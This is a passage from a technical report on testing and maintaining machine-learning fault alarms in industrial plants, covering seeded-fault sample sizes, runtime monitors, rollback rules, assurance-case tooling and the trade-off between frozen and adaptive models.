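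Developers who see the results every month may gradually tune the model to this set of faults. A second set, which only the verifiers can use, helps to detect this. Engineers should add new kinds of failure as they find them but report results on the original faults separately, so that easier additions do not hide a drop in performance on the original faults.

### How many seeded faults are enough

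A seeded-fault test can put an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Quality Digest gives the same formula for product reliability under the name "success run theorem". For a miss rate below 5%, it gives the 59 consecutive catches mentioned earlier. A miss rate below 1% takes 299. If the plant decides in advance to tolerate a miss or two, the numbers rise:

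| Claim at 95% confidence | No misses allowed | Up to one miss | Up to two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest test, with 59 faults, saves effort but often fails alarms that meet the limit. An alarm that actually misses 1.2% of worn bearings is well inside a 5% limit, but it would fail this test about half the time. It would pass a test with 124 faults and up to two misses allowed about 81% of the time. An alarm that misses 4.1% also meets the limit, but would pass the 59-fault test only about one time in 12.

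The plant should set the number of tests and the pass mark before testing begins, because managers may be tempted to repeat a failed test until the alarm passes. An alarm that misses exactly 5% of faults has about a 5% chance of passing any one 59-fault test, but a 45% chance of passing at least one of 12.

The formula also requires independent tests, as *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) states in its definition of a success run. Recording ten damaged bearings at 30 speeds gives 300 recordings, but if the alarm catches one recording of a bearing, it will probably catch the others. In the worst case, the 300 recordings amount to only ten tests, and catching all ten bearings would leave a possible miss rate of up to 26%. A catch should count only if the alarm comes early enough for staff to act.

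### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

Seeded faults, like those in the factory studies, tend to be clear-cut ones that engineers have already thought of. A real bearing may wear slowly, in several places at once and under a changing load.

Suppose 80% of real faults resemble the seeded ones, and the alarm misses 1% of those and 40% of the rest. The alarm could pass a test of 299 seeded faults and still miss 8.8% of real faults, almost nine times its miss rate for faults like the seeded ones.

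Worn parts from the plant's own machines make better test faults than invented ones, because the wear is real. Fitters can install them on a test rig and record them at several speeds. But most of these parts come from faults that someone noticed, so they may not include the kinds of fault that the alarm misses.

The plant can also compare the test result with its failure records. If the true miss rate were 1%, two or more misses among 20 real faults would occur less than 2% of the time, so that many misses would be strong evidence that the seeded faults were too easy to detect.

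Seeded faults measure changes in an alarm's sensitivity more reliably than they measure its true miss rate. If the alarm caught 57 of 59 seeded faults in January and catches 45 of the same faults in June, it has lost sensitivity, even if none of the faults is perfectly realistic. An unchanged result is less conclusive, because the alarm may have become worse at detecting faults outside the set.

### Who watches the indicators, and when to go back

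Someone has to act on these results, and a plant could give the job to a safety engineer whose pay does not depend on output and who can block an update. Useful indicators include the seeded-fault miss rate, the lead time of real alarms, the number of demands on the trip and the change in miss rate since the first approval. A CUSUM chart of the scores given to seeded faults could reveal a slow decline before the alarm starts to miss the faults.

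The argument for giving alarm limits a separate owner rests on the theory of production pressure and the independence that AMLAS requires, not on a trial. However, a safety engineer who faces no consequences for false alarms may set the limits so low that operators start to ignore the alarms. The engineer should therefore have to report false alarms too.

The last control is a rule for returning to the approved version. The plant might switch back to it automatically if a new model fails the reference set, exceeds the cumulative cap or has no current test result. Staff need to keep the old model together with its limit, signal processing and baseline, and should practise restoring them.

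Going back to the old model may not help if the machine itself has changed. If the plant fits a faster motor and the new model fails its test, the old model may be no better, because it learned from the slower motor. The plant would then need to rely on the hazard-based limit and scheduled inspections until engineers approve a model for the new conditions.

Delavari and colleagues also recommend limits on how quickly settings can change, minimum times between changes and rules for rollback. Their experiment measured 960 combinations of settings on a factory-inspection test bed, with the settings chosen before each run, so it did not test whether these recommendations prevent accidents.

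### Demonstrations in simulation

A runtime monitor checks a model's output against a written rule while the model runs. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a simulated car. The monitor checked whether the vision model detected any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames.

In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the vision model failed 31 times without any internal warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In the other two failures, the vision model labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule did not cover that mistake.

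These results are promising, but because they cover only 31 failures, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang also identified failures using the same rule that the monitor enforces, which partly guarantees a high detection rate. Their proposed rule for the statue error requires knowing that the object is really a pedestrian, and this information is available in a simulator but not to a car on the road.

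A similar monitor for the pump could check that the model raises an alarm whenever measured vibration stays above 4.5 mm/s for ten minutes. It would catch a retrained model that ignored obvious wear, but would miss a fault that barely raised vibration.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method for checking whether software can adapt quickly enough to a coming change. It divides the size of the predicted change by the size of change from which the software has recovered safely before. If the ratio exceeds 1, the method lowers the risk the software may take and uses a "shield" to replace dangerous actions. For example, if a pump monitor has recovered safely from speed changes of up to 10% and the plant plans one of 25%, the ratio is 2.5 and the plant should add manual checks.

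Tomashevskiy tested the idea on simulated cars merging into traffic, with ten random seeds.

| Version | Unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a change | Unsafe steps in the worst 1,000-step period |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Penalty during learning | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Shield | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% |

The protected versions did better, but two rows report a worst 1,000-step period that is safer than the average one, which is impossible. Traffic conditions also changed about every two steps, so each period contained hundreds of changes and could not show recovery from a single one. None of the versions had an ordinary shield with a fixed threshold, so the benefit may come from the shield rather than from predicting the speed of change. The idea is sensible, but this experiment is weak support for it.

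### Prototypes and proposals

Repeating a whole assurance case after every update would be slow, so some researchers try to find the parts that a change affects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype built for the emergency brake of a driverless factory vehicle. Engineers tag each piece of evidence with terms such as "braking distance" and write it as a formula or measurement where possible. When something changes, a search finds the affected evidence and the software marks any that no longer holds.

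In one example, the case treats a false stop as a loss of performance rather than a danger. That is true only if the vehicle behind keeps a safe distance. If the factory lets vehicles travel closer together, the prototype can flag this assumption and show that false stops have become a safety problem.

If the search finds that all the evidence still holds, engineers update the recorded values. If some no longer holds, they may be able to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. A larger change, such as a new type of model output, may require them to rebuild the argument. Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests anyway, because the argument may have gaps. For example, an engineer who never tagged the lubricant as relevant would get no warning when the plant changed it.

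*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) also describes software that helps maintain an assurance case after changes, a task that people do under AMLAS. Both projects show how the work could become faster. A useful trial would introduce known changes and count how many pieces of invalid evidence the software failed to flag.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint, goes further but reports no trial. It proposes measuring how far a robot's behaviour has moved from the range that assessors certified. If the robot has changed, it would lose some of its freedom to act. If its surroundings have changed, assessors would have to certify it again, even though the software is the same. The paper acknowledges that no single number can measure this distance, so a plant would have to choose several indirect measures. It also proposes making every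 confirmed failure a compulsory test in the next certification, which would be a simple and useful rule for a pump alarm.

### Frozen models and bounded adaptation

Engineers disagree about whether a safety-related model should change at all after approval. The best argument for freezing it is that the evidence still applies to the software in use. A plant can test one version thoroughly, and investigators can run the same version again after an accident. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes at least 299 seeded faults for one frozen model, but 3,588 a year for a model that changes every month. Feng and colleagues' simulations also show how a series of acceptable updates can together make a model worse. Some of the standards and draft rules described earlier restrict learning in service for similar reasons.

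But a frozen model can become less accurate as its surroundings change. The strongest evidence is the milling study, in which average accuracy fell from 94% to 52% on data collected 18 months later. Faster production can have a similar effect without any wear. On Delavari and colleagues' inspection line, the vision model stayed fixed, but raising the conveyor speed from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s cut the time available for each decision by three-quarters, so even a correct decision could come too late to sort the part.

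Supporters of adaptation argue that a model should learn from the new conditions within limits approved in advance. US medical regulators now allow a version of this for AI software in medical devices, under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need a new submission.

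For the pump, such a plan might allow monthly retraining on new recordings if the miss rate stays below 5% and the model passes the reference set. A new type of sensor would need full approval. The plan must be narrow to be useful, but Feng and colleagues note that a company has an incentive to list as many future changes as it can. A very broad plan would have the same weakness as a wide permitted band.

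Feng and colleagues' simulations also support adaptation. Their stricter rules controlled the decline without blocking many more good updates. However, those guarantees assume stable conditions, so the evidence is weakest when conditions change, which is the main reason to adapt.

Frozen models and models that keep learning both need continued testing, so the choice between them depends on how quickly conditions change and how long it takes to test a new version. Suppose an alarm's frozen model starts with a miss rate of 4.1%, and wear raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points a month. The rate will reach a 5% limit after nine months. If engineers need two weeks to test a replacement, they can replace the frozen model every six months, and continuous learning would add risk for little benefit.

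Freezing the model is much harder at a plant like the pigment factory, where the system trains a new model after every product change. Engineers cannot tear 59 meshes for each batch, but they could test the retraining procedure instead. They would run it on recordings from at least 59 separate batches with torn meshes, including some that tore during the two-hour training period, and count how many tears the resulting models missed.
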